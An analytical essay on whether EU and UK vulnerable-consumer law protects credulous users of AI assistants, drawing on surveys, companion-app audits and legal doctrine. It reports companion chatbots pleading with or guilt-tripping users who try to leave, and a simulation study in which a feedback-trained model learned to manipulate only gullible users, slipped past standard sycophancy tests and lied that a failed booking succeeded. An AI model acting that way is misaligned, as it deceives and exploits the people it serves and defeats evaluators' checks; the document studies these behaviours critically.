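# Vulnerable-consumer law and credulous users of AI assistants

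## What does the law mean by a credulous or vulnerable consumer?

Consumer law governs dealings between businesses and people who buy for private purposes. Most of it assumes that buyers can look after themselves once they have honest information. Vulnerable-consumer law covers buyers for whom this assumption fails: children, people with dementia, the recently bereaved, and people who believe too much of what sellers tell them. Lawmakers wrote many of these rules with doorstep salesmen, toy advertisements and moneylenders in mind.

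It is much less clear how far the same rules apply to AI assistants, the conversational AI products that companies ("providers") offer to the public. These range from general chatbots such as ChatGPT to AI companions, which providers design or market as a friend, partner or confidant. Some users, called low-understanding users here, have mistaken beliefs about what such a product is, what it can do or what its provider is paid to make it do. A provider may earn money from those mistakes, and a court might treat that as ordinary business or as a legal wrong.

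### The imagined consumer

To decide whether an advertisement or subscription page is misleading, judges ask how an imagined consumer would respond to it. In the EU this is the average consumer, whom courts take to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In the US it is the reasonable consumer, the benchmark for deciding whether a practice is deceptive. Judges use an imagined consumer because somebody will misread almost any message that reaches thousands or millions of people, so banning every message that could mislead someone would ban nearly all advertising. Waiting for proof that most readers had been misled would delay action and require a survey each time.

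In *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), its guidance on the British rules, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) calls the average consumer a "notional construct" and explains that a case needs no evidence of an effect on actual consumers. EU courts work in much the same way, according to *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC* by the Czech legal scholar Ondrejová (2025). They do not count how many people a practice influenced, and judges decide how alert the average consumer is as a question of law, without expert witnesses. A practice can therefore mislead many people and still be lawful if the judge thinks a careful person would not have been misled.

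How careful the law assumes consumers to be is a policy choice. German courts used to judge advertising by its effect on a hasty and generally uncritical consumer. The European Court of Justice preferred to assume a more careful one, and Duivenvoorde (2013) gives two reasons in *The Protection of Vulnerable Consumers under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive*. Strict national rules were hindering trade between member states, and EU policy assumed that information was enough to protect consumers. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD), the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, then wrote the careful consumer into legislation.

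An advertisement might say that a pill "supports your memory" and add in a note underneath that it treats no disease. If the law judges the advertisement by its effect on a careful reader, it is probably allowed, and people who mistook the pill for a dementia cure bear the loss. If the law judges it by its effect on a gullible reader, it is probably prohibited, but every seller then has to write for the least attentive person in the audience. Duivenvoorde says all marketing would have to be "idiot proof", and he thinks mass-media advertising would become practically impossible.

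EU legislators compromised. The first draft of the UCPD drew complaints that the average-consumer standard would strip the law of its protective character, so they added a test under which courts judge some practices by their effect on the average member of a vulnerable group. This person is still assumed to have some common sense. Ondrejová, citing a 2003 judgment of the Court of Justice, writes that a vulnerable consumer who reads "eat your apples" will not conclude that doctors are now unnecessary.

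### Credulity, ignorance, impaired judgment and dependence

The UCPD names three grounds of vulnerability: infirmity of mind or body, age, and credulity. Age and infirmity refer to causes of vulnerability, whereas credulity describes only a result, a readiness to believe claims that most people would doubt. Duivenvoorde objects that a ground this broad could cover any vulnerable group.

The CMA sees the same breadth as useful. Its guidance treats "credulity" as neutral about why people believe, and its example is consumers who may more readily believe false green claims because they care a great deal about the environment. On this reading, a user who takes warm, fluent conversation as proof that they are talking to a human could count as credulous without any finding about their intelligence or health. But Duivenvoorde's objection still applies, because a court has to decide who belongs to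 the group.

Three other conditions look like credulity from outside and call for different cures.

Credulity differs from ignorance, which is the lack of a fact. A sceptical engineer may not know that an assistant's product tip is an advertisement, and a clear label solves that problem. The same label may do little for a credulous user if he trusts the assistant's friendly voice more than the small print.

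Impaired judgment is difficulty weighing facts that the person already has. Duivenvoorde draws here on the psychologist Steinberg's work on adolescents. They know as well as adults do that certain behaviour is risky but have less control over their impulses, so more information would not help them much.

Dependent buyers may understand the product and reason well about it, but they cannot easily walk away because the seller supplies something missing from the rest of their life. Some of the research that Duivenvoorde reviews suggests that socially isolated people meet part of their need for company through commercial contacts, and may listen to a door-to-door salesperson because they want to talk to someone.

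These conditions overlap in real people. Loneliness, for example, can make a person want to believe. They can also develop over time. A user who downloads an AI companion out of curiosity doesn't depend on it that day, but may depend on it a good deal by the tenth monthly payment.

All four conditions concern a buyer's ability to cope with a seller. Duivenvoorde separates ability from exposure (someone who is home all day meets more doorstep sellers) and from consequences (the same bad loan does more damage to a poor borrower). The UCPD defines its hypothetical consumers mostly by ability. Such a rule can miss a borrower who understands a loan but is financially ruined by it.

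### Trait or situation

A widow who overpays for a funeral in the week after a death may have been a shrewd buyer a month earlier, so whether she counts as a vulnerable consumer depends on whether vulnerability is a lasting trait or a passing situation. *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (McSpedden-Brown and Odoko, 2023), a paper for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, finds both ideas in the literature. On the "class-based" view, certain groups are inherently or persistently vulnerable because of characteristics such as age or education. On the "state-based" view, vulnerability comes from a combination of factors inside and outside the person, some of them temporary, and anyone can experience it. The OECD's 2010 handbook for policymakers includes a similar example of a grieving buyer.

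The case for defining vulnerability by traits is mainly practical, since sellers can tell in advance whom the law protects and regulators can plan. Critics reply that this approach stigmatises whole groups, overlooks the real causes of bad decisions and ignores what sellers do. The situational view avoids these problems, but it treats everyone as potentially vulnerable, which makes it harder to identify the people who most need help. Ondrejová finds a partial answer in the UCPD's wording, which covers only "particularly" vulnerable consumers. She reads that word as a threshold, so extra protection applies only to consumers whose vulnerability exceeds the ordinary weakness every buyer has.

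The evidence that traits such as age make consumers vulnerable is weaker than most people would guess. Duivenvoorde compares four surveys of consumer fraud and other unfair practices, from the UK, the Netherlands, the US and Canada. In three of them, older people were victims less often than other age groups, and the Dutch survey found no link with age. People with low incomes and little education were victims slightly more often. The surveys date from the 2000s, and the British researchers suggested that older people may under-report fraud. One proposed explanation for the results is that older buyers make up for slower processing with experience. If so, they may not have the same advantage with AI assistants, since experience with salesmen teaches little about a product that hardly anyone had used before 2022.

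Lawmakers and regulators increasingly recognise that circumstances can make consumers vulnerable. The CMA's guidance includes mourning, divorce and the loss of a job. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2026 to replace the UCPD, would keep credulity as a source of vulnerability and add a grave "misfortune or circumstance", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

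Users who understand little about AI assistants fit neither picture neatly. Ondrejová distinguishes causes inside the consumer, such as illness, from outside causes, among which she includes ignorance of a particular market. A false belief about an AI assistant belongs with the outside causes. It can last for years, like a trait, and then end quickly when someone explains the mistake. Unlike old age, it may also persist partly because of the provider's design.

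### Three legal techniques and four questions

Legislators have found three main ways to help weak buyers.

The law can protect vulnerable consumers by lowering the benchmark, so that a court judges the same conduct by its effect on a more vulnerable imagined consumer. Duivenvoorde's example is a toy advertisement between children's television programmes, which a court assesses from the children's point of view. This extends ordinary deception law with few new rules, but someone has to define the group, and he thinks the UCPD does this badly.

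Lawmakers can forbid exploitation, in which case the court looks at what the seller did with the buyer's weakness. US consumer finance law, for example, bans abusive practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding. Duivenvoorde would like European courts to move in this direction and ask whether the trader exploited someone's vulnerability in the particular case, and he notes that some already do. This approach doesn't require anyone to define a vulnerable group. The hard part is deciding when profit becomes exploitation, since nearly every business makes some money from customers who misunderstood something.

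The law can also require sellers to check a customer's circumstances. Suitability rules in finance require advisers to recommend only products that fit the particular customer. Similarly, the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, requires firms to consider customers' needs and characteristics, including vulnerability, at every stage of the relationship. A seller can break a rule like this by failing to ask, without saying anything false. Such rules also require firms to learn more about their customers, which some customers won't welcome.

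Doctrines that share a technique can still work very differently. Four questions bring the differences out:

1. What triggers the rule? It might be a false statement, a manipulative design, a personal recommendation, or the mere fact that the buyer belongs to a protected group.
2. What must the seller know? Some rules require actual knowledge of the weakness. Others, like the British version of the vulnerable-group test, are satisfied if the seller could reasonably have foreseen it.
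3. What does the rule demand? A label is cheap. A redesign costs more, and a duty to turn the customer away costs the sale.
4. What remedy follows? A fine paid to the state may deter the next provider and return nothing to the person who lost money.

A doctrine can be easy to trigger and still do little for a victim if it provides no remedy.

### How AI assistants earn money

Whether a provider gains from a user's mistake depends on how it earns revenue. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, advertising, business products and usage-based access to its models. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and a free tier supported by advertising, which launched in February 2026. At the end of August, OpenAI put its advertising revenue at $1 billion a year. By early December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put it at $3 billion, according to EconoTimes'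 *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The December figure extrapolates a burst of Cyber Monday spending to a full year, so it may overstate annual revenue. ChatGPT ads had more than 100,000 advertisers by the time they reached 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

Providers can also sell things inside the product, such as extra messages or a virtual gift for a companion character. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the UCPD as the product of a market that pre-dated subscription-based digital services and in-app purchases.

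AI companies can profit from different mistakes depending on how they make money. A company that sells subscriptions profits from any false belief that keeps a person paying, and one that sells advertising profits when users mistake paid suggestions for neutral advice. A companion app can profit from a user's attachment through in-app purchases, even if the user has no false beliefs. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's weekly users misunderstands something important about it, that is ten million people. But courts do not define the average consumer statistically, so that number alone would not lower the level of care they expect the average consumer to take.

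Three hypothetical cases show how this could work in practice. All three leave open what the provider said and knew, because legal answers often depend on those facts.

Case A is an older man who pays every month for an AI companion that he believes is a person. A lawyer would probably cite his age first, though the surveys suggest that age alone explains little. He is better described as credulous, or as ignorant if nobody told him it was an AI. If he would keep paying after learning the truth, he is better described as dependent, and correcting his belief would not end the problem.

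Case B is a user already in debt who follows an assistant's sponsored suggestion of a loan. She may not have noticed that the suggestion was an advertisement, or she may have noticed but been too worried about the rent to care. Her situation makes her vulnerable, largely because a loan that would only annoy a richer borrower could ruin her financially.

In Case C, a user buys the premium tier of an assistant, believing that it checks medical facts before it answers. He is not old, ill or in distress, and he may be a careful shopper. If a reasonably well-informed person could make the same mistake after reading the provider's sales page, ordinary deception law may be enough, without vulnerable-consumer law. If only an unusually trusting reader would make it, his claim depends on whether a court accepts such readers as a vulnerable group.

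## Who trusts AI assistants too much, and do companies profit from it?

Cases A, B and C are hypothetical. How much they should worry a legislator depends on whether many users misunderstand AI assistants, whether the products treat those users differently from everyone else, and whether providers' revenue depends on those users. Any of these could be true without the others. Researchers have good evidence that some users misunderstand AI assistants, one striking simulation result on different treatment, and almost no evidence on revenue.

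### People who know less about AI want it more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who understood AI less tended to be keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, between 64% and 74% of each group guessed that those who understand AI best are the keenest to use it. All 36 executives they surveyed at a large European insurer said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

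The researchers tested people's knowledge instead of relying on what people thought they knew. One version of the test had 25 multiple-choice questions on topics such as where companies use algorithms, how the technology works and which rules apply to it. The other had 17 questions they chose from drafts by Claude and ChatGPT.

The studies measured receptivity in different ways, which makes their agreement more convincing. Among 234 undergraduates, low scorers were more willing to let a chatbot write their essays and poems. Among 401 online workers, low scorers reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. In a third sample of 1,006 people, which roughly matched the US population, participants said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five jobs, such as inventing a recipe or training new employees. Every ten extra correct answers on the 25-question test was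 associated with an average shift of about one point towards the human on a seven-point scale.

The strength of the link varies widely. Test scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in past use among the online workers, but only about 0.5% of the variation in how 1,000 people rated AI products in general. Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries, where they had to use AI jobs, courses and coding activity as a stand-in for what the public knows. That association shrank by about 40% once they adjusted for income, schooling and life expectancy.

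Their explanation is that AI looks like magic to people who don't know how it works. If a program can predict whether a joke will be funny, they may suppose that it has a sense of humour, whereas someone who knows about pattern matching can explain the prediction without one. Low scorers did describe AI as more magical and reported more awe, and these feelings helped explain their greater interest. In the last study, low scorers were keener than high scorers on using AI for tasks that seem to call for human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. High scorers were keener on using it for tasks such as checking a news outlet's sources.

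This fits AI companions well, since their selling point is the appearance of human qualities, although Tully and colleagues didn't test any. It fits the subscriber in Case C badly. Low scorers rated AI as less capable than high scorers did and feared its effect on humanity more, but they still wanted it. A person who finds a chatbot awe-inspiring doesn't necessarily believe its medical answers, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone accepted a false one. They also measured knowledge without changing it, so the studies can't show that teaching people about AI would reduce their interest.

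Tully and colleagues nonetheless conclude from the link that companies may do better to direct their marketing and product development at people with low AI literacy. For these customers, an "aura of magic" may increase sales, and explaining how the technology works may reduce them. The researchers add that nobody should take this as a call to exploit such customers, and that companies should design the products with their welfare in mind. The advice is hard to reconcile with the warning, because a provider that followed the advice would have a commercial reason not to correct its customers' misunderstandings. *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), the American Marketing Association's summary of the research, includes a discussion question about where marketers should draw the line between exciting consumers and misleading them.

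### What users believe about chatbots

Being keen on AI is not a mistake in itself. Surveys give more direct evidence of what people believe, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that about 17% of 1,344 US adults surveyed in November 2026 thought some current AIs are sentient. The institute found 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its margin of error is about three points. University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* describes an older survey with a broader measure, in which two-thirds of respondents credited tools like ChatGPT with some degree of consciousness.

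*How the World Lives with AI*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), draws on a year of surveys of more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Of those surveyed, 36.3% had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. CIP summarizes this as one in three people believing that their AI might be conscious, which is a stronger claim than the answers support. People can have such a feeling during a conversation and dismiss it afterwards.

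The 17% is the most reliable of these figures, because it comes from a question about belief and has barely changed in five years. Sentience Institute also found that the share of people who saw AI as having feelings rose between 2021 and 2023 and then fell back, even as AI use grew rapidly. Mass use therefore does not seem to be spreading the belief. But people who held it in 2021 had few AI products to use. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults now use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. If believers use chatbots as much as other people do, far more of them now use one regularly.

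None of these figures includes people like the man in Case A, who thinks he is talking to a human. His belief is more clearly wrong than the belief that a machine is sentient, because philosophers disagree about what sentience requires.

Evidence about trust in what chatbots say is thinner. In CIP's surveys, 55% of people trusted AI chatbots, and 58% trusted them more than they trusted their elected representatives, though that comparison may mostly reflect distrust of the representatives. Trust is excessive only when it exceeds the reliability of the answers, and CIP did not compare the two. More worryingly, 44.5% felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to an AI, while 4.8% felt less certain. CIP argues that an AI system can reinforce a false belief without producing any false information, by always being agreeable. That is plausible, but these results are self-reported, and some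 people may have become more certain because the assistant gave them good reasons.

In a poll that Elon University ran in May 2026, 39% of Americans who use chatbots said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Users who trust an assistant completely would probably deny both, so a poll like this may miss many of the people vulnerable-consumer law is meant to protect. Credulity doesn't explain all reliance on AI, since one in five of CIP's respondents would rely on it for emotional support even knowing that the support isn't "genuine".

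These surveys leave little doubt that millions of people hold questionable beliefs about AI, but they do not show how many lose money because of those beliefs.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Researchers have looked most closely for commercial pressure in companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, studied what happens when a user says goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye instead of just closing the app in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones.

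In the audit, GPT-4o played the user on six popular apps. It chatted for four exchanges and then sent a farewell, 200 times on each app. Two coders checked the replies to the farewells for six tactics, including making the user feel guilty, hinting that they would miss something, and acting out physical restraint. They found at least one tactic in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the rate across all 1,200 farewells is 31%.

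The difference between the apps matters more than the average because it shows that a provider can offer a companion that lets users leave. But outside auditors can't tell whether a company's staff wrote a tactic into the product or the model learned it in training.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye, and got either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies that the researchers had copied from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, in an exchange on a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table gives the averages.

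| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something the user will miss | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

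The hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") kept people in the conversation longest. Compared with the neutral reply, it made readers no more likely to quit, warn others or want the company sued, although they rated it as more manipulative. A provider that tuned its product for retention could therefore end up using the tactic that users punish least.

Curiosity kept people talking after the hint, and anger prompted short, irritated replies to the cruder tactics. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many participants kept replying just to be polite.

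The hint did not depend on a false belief, since the researchers had told participants that Jessie was an AI. In a further experiment, it worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. De Freitas and colleagues did not break the results down by knowledge of AI, so credulous users may or may not be more susceptible. The gain they measured was small, at most about 80 extra seconds of attention, and no participant spent any money.

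In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) looked for dark patterns in five of the most popular companion apps (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky). Dark patterns are interface designs that distort a user's choices or information for the designer's benefit and at the user's expense. In November 2025, the researchers followed a script in each app. They signed up, used the free version, bought in-app currency and a subscription, and then cancelled. They counted 276 dark patterns across the five apps.

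Most of these concerned payment. Paradot told the user that the companion was forming memories, then displayed an offer to upgrade when the user clicked to see them. Replika placed the companion's avatar behind the subscription screen and had it express pleasure at purchases. Linky, Paradot and Replika gave the relationship a level that rose with certain actions and unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". When the researchers said they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's companion pleaded with them to stay.

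Some design features could also cause the mistakes that make someone a low-understanding user. Linky lets people chat with both humans and AI characters, and its notifications don't make clear which is which. Paradot gives its characters jobs and home cities, in the style of a dating profile. Features like these might have contributed to the conclusion reached by a man in Case A's position. Case C has parallels too, since Rauh and colleagues recorded claims of "infinite" memory and a promise that the companion would become "smarter, more emotionally aware" after payment.

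Counts like these involve judgment. The researchers disagreed about roughly one dark pattern in twelve, mostly over when ordinary selling becomes manipulation. They examined the design but not its effect on users, and left the treatment of different groups of users to future work.

Both research teams mostly used new accounts or fresh conversations and encountered the tactics within a few minutes, so the apps seem to apply them to everybody. Tactics triggered by a farewell may still reach some users more than others, because a person who says goodbye to a companion is probably treating it as company, while someone who just closes the window won't see them. De Freitas and colleagues did find farewells more often in longer conversations, but this is weak evidence that the tactics reach the most attached users, since a longer conversation also has more room for the word "bye".

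### A model that learned to pick out the gullible

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation to show how a model could come to treat gullible users differently without anyone planning it. The paper starts from companies' commercial incentive to train models on users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies normally pay people to rate a model's answers during training, whereas users' ratings are free and track what keeps customers happy.

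The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and used other models to simulate its users. They trained it on the simulated users' ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and trained it again. In one scenario, the user talks to a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", rewarded encouragement to give in. Each user had a short profile, and those of the gameable users implied that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot.

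Suppose 2% of users are gameable, meaning they want encouragement that displeases the other 98%. A model then scores highest by using clues about users to encourage only the gameable ones. Training produced such a model, which still gave everyone else ordinary advice. This happened even when the researchers removed the statements that the gameable users were gullible.

When 2% of users were gameable, standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) missed the harmful behaviour, with the trained model doing no worse than the original. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the behaviour. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some scenarios and backfired in others. In a travel-booking scenario, the model trained without the filter learned to lie that a failed booking had gone through,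 while the model trained with it learned to talk users out of booking.

The study's obvious weakness is that its users were simulated. A sentence in a profile may be a much clearer clue than anything a real person reveals. The model was also small, even by 2024 standards. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting, but argue that the incentive arises even if only a small minority of real users rate answers this way. They also expect stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective, and note that an experiment on real people would be expensive and ethically doubtful.

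The experiment shows how this behavior can arise, but not that any product on sale behaves this way. Providers are best placed to check, because they could compare how an assistant answers similar requests from users with different histories. An outside auditor with a new account would probably see nothing wrong, because the account would contain no clues for the model to use. Whether a provider that never checked could still count as knowing about the behavior is a separate legal question.

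### Advertising and the missing revenue figures

In January 2026 OpenAI decided to put advertising into ChatGPT. Other chatbot apps had carried ads before, including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai when De Freitas and colleagues audited them, and HiWaifu, which played a full-screen video ad every time the user opened a chat. ChatGPT has a much larger audience, more than 100 million people in Europe alone, according to Goutbeek's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank.

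Goutbeek argues that advertising gives a provider reasons to exploit trust. Emotional dependence makes it harder for a user to switch to a rival. An agreeable, humanlike assistant keeps people talking, and what they confide makes the advertising more valuable. An assistant can also change what users believe and prefer, and advertisers will pay for that ability.

Goutbeek's argument is about incentives and rests partly on an analogy with social media. The paper's summary offers no evidence that ChatGPT has treated users differently since the advertisements arrived. De Freitas and colleagues note that subscriptions and in-app purchases create some of the same pressure, but advertising probably adds to it. Under a flat monthly fee, an extra hour of chat uses the provider's computing power and earns money only if it makes the user more likely to renew. If the provider can show advertisements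 during that hour, it earns money directly.

CIP found that only about 34% of people trusted the companies that make AI chatbots, far fewer than trusted the chatbots themselves. This might make sponsored suggestions inside a chat unusually persuasive, because a user who would be wary of a message from the company may be less wary when the same suggestion appears in a conversation with the assistant. The borrower in Case B is most at risk if she mistakes the loan offer for the assistant's own view. A test would need to compare how often people with low and high AI literacy notice that a suggestion is sponsored, and how often they act on it. Neither Goutbeek nor CIP makes this comparison.

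The claim about revenue has the least support of the three. Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI, and told the undergraduates that the chatbot would be free. People who use AI more may not spend more on it. OpenAI's business customers may understand the product well, and the company's advertising figures are totals that aren't broken down by type of user. Even the companion-app studies, which record many attempts to sell, contain no sales data.

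A provider could test fairly cheaply whether it profits from users' misunderstanding. It could show a random half of its paying users a plain statement of what the assistant is, what it can't do and who pays for its suggestions, check that they understood it, and compare the two groups' renewals over the following months. On a free tier, it could compare clicks on advertisements instead. If the informed users renewed or clicked much less, that would mean misunderstanding had been bringing in money. Regulators have had to ask whether the same is true of payday lenders. If the two groups renewed at similar rates, users would more likely be staying out of dependence or satisfaction, and a rule that only corrected false beliefs would change little.

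## Does EU unfair-practices law protect credulous users of AI assistants today?

Under EU unfair-practices law, a user's misunderstanding about an AI assistant matters only if the provider's conduct links it to a decision about a product. Even then, courts and authorities judge that conduct by its effect on an imagined consumer who is usually more careful than a credulous user. The Digital Fairness Act would change parts of this scheme, but for now national authorities apply the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) through their own countries' laws.

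### What makes a practice unfair

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) applies to anything a trader does, says or leaves out that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. It applies before, during and after a sale, so it covers how a companion app treats someone who subscribed a year ago.

Sales pages and subscription screens clearly count as commercial practices, but a chatbot's own replies are harder to classify. When Nomi's companion pleaded with Rauh and colleagues not to leave, its messages were aimed at getting them to keep the product. It would be odd if a provider could use a character to do what its salesmen may not. An answer about Roman history looks more like the product itself than a commercial practice.

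The general ban applies only to practices that meet two conditions. First, the practice must fall short of professional diligence, the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader acting honestly and in good faith. Nobody has settled what this requires of companion apps. An authority could cite Flourish, the wellness app that let users say goodbye without pressure, as an example.

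Second, the practice must materially distort consumers' economic behaviour, or be likely to. A practice does this if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. A transactional decision is one about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, or to use a contractual right. Deciding to do nothing also counts, such as letting a subscription renew.

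This definition excludes much of what worries people about AI companions. Ondrejová points out that the UCPD protects economic behaviour but not social or cultural behaviour. If a user sees less of his friends because he prefers talking to a companion, the UCPD doesn't protect him unless the provider also distorted a decision about the product. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a manipulative farewell kept users talking for an extra minute or so, and it isn't clear that staying would count as such a decision.

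Most cases fall under two more specific bans, on misleading and aggressive practices. A provider can mislead by giving false information, or by presenting accurate information deceptively, about matters such as the nature of the product or its expected results. It can also mislead by leaving out or obscuring information that the average consumer needs. Failing to make a commercial purpose clear is one such omission, which matters for the sponsored loan in Case B.

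Under the UCPD, courts and authorities can stop a practice without proof that anyone lost money or that the trader meant harm. They can also require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is inadequate. Since May 2022, an amendment has required member states to give harmed consumers remedies of their own, such as compensation or the right to end the contract.

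### The average consumer, from eggs to loans

Nearly all of these rules refer to the average consumer. The European Court of Justice gave the standard description of this consumer in *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a dispute about claims on egg packaging, and EU legislators copied it into the UCPD. Critics have long objected that real buyers are less rational than this average consumer. An Italian court put that objection to the Court of Justice in *Compass Banca*, decided in November 2024.

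Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, describe how Compass Banca offered customers insurance when they signed for a personal loan, although the policies covered risks unrelated to the loan. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, found that many customers believed the two came as one package. It attributed this to framing, the tendency to choose differently depending on how someone presents the options. The AGCM had wanted the bank to leave seven days between the signing of the loan and the signing of the insurance, which the bank thought disproportionate. In 2019 it fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice.

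On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer should still be the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory. The Court kept the average consumer as the benchmark but said that this benchmark had never excluded human limits. A "reasonably" well-informed consumer knows only what one can fairly expect them to know, and in technical markets may be unable to understand an offer without a clear explanation. A "reasonably" observant consumer can have cognitive biases.

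The Court then made the concession hard to use, because a risk of bias isn't enough to make a practice unfair. It must be "duly" established that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular situation. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the judgment, adds that offering the loan and the insurance together is not aggressive in itself, even if it is likely to create a framing bias. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the same framing could still be a misleading action, depending on the circumstances.

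The *Compass Banca* judgment helps people with weaknesses that most buyers share, but not people who are unusually trusting. Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, quotes the Court's statement that a practice is not banned if it is likely "only to mislead a very credulous or naïve consumer". People who are more credulous than most must therefore rely on the vulnerable-group test.

Some mistakes about AI assistants may be common enough for the law to protect consumers who make them. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, recalls that people soon became emotionally involved with ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, participants who knew that Jessie was an AI kept replying to her out of politeness. A lawyer could argue that the average consumer responds socially to a machine that talks, even when he knows what it is. But the Court's standard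 would require evidence that this response changed what people bought or kept, which the experiment did not test.

The benchmark also changes with public knowledge. Fekete (2025), in *Should We Be Afraid of AI-Based Manipulation?*, describes Hungarian authorities that expect consumers to act rationally but don't expect them to check whether advertisements are true. She asks whether consumers must now learn new things to meet the benchmark. If they must, it will rise as AI becomes familiar. A court might have excused someone in 2022 for not knowing that chatbots invent facts, but is less likely to do so now. People who haven't kept up would then fall further below the benchmark, and Tully and colleagues' results suggest that these people are also the keenest to use AI.

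### Practices aimed at a particular group

The UCPD has two ways to lower the benchmark, and lawyers often confuse them. The simpler one applies when a trader directs a practice at a particular group, and it replaces the average consumer with the average member of that group. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the group is vulnerable or that the trader could foresee any harm.

Under this rule, if a provider followed Tully and colleagues' marketing advice and designed a campaign for people with low AI literacy, a court could judge the campaign by its effect on the average member of that group. The provider's marketing plan would be the best evidence against it. But a provider can avoid the rule by advertising to everyone and letting credulous users sign up on their own. Duivenvoorde also finds it unclear how the rule applies to a mixed audience, or to an advertisement that reaches the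 general public but is really aimed at one part of it.

### The vulnerable-group test, phrase by phrase

Article 5(3) of the UCPD deals with groups that a practice affects even though the trader did not target them. A claimant must meet all of its several conditions.

The group must be "particularly vulnerable to the practice or the underlying product", so the weakness can concern either the sales method or the thing sold. Someone with early dementia might see through a pushy subscription page but be unable to remember that the companion he talks to every evening is a program.

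The vulnerability must result from mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and lawyers disagree about whether this list is complete. The preamble to the UCPD introduces the same grounds with "such as", and the European Commission's guidance calls them "indicative only". Duivenvoorde also reads the list as open. Ondrejová thinks it is closed, because the binding text lacks that phrase and member states may not add to a directive that harmonises the law fully. On her reading, debt, unemployment and poor digital skills are not grounds in themselves.

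Ondrejová interprets the listed grounds generously, which makes that reading less severe than it sounds. She includes addiction, pregnancy, bereavement and a low level of education under infirmity. A user who could not stop paying for an AI companion might claim addiction, although a court would probably want medical evidence. Someone who is only lonely or short of money would find it harder to qualify. Users with low understanding can rely on credulity, which both sides accept as a ground.

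The harder condition for credulous users to meet is that the group must be "clearly identifiable". Children are easy to identify, at least in principle. Ondrejová doubts that any of the vulnerable groups has clear boundaries, and Duivenvoorde asks to whom the group must be identifiable. Credulity is the most difficult case because the obvious definition is circular. If the group consists of everyone who believed the claim, every misleading practice creates its own vulnerable group. A court would need a way to identify members that doesn't depend on whether they believed the claim. Researchers can measure who understands AI, as Tully and colleagues did with a literacy test, but people don't take that test before signing up for a chatbot.

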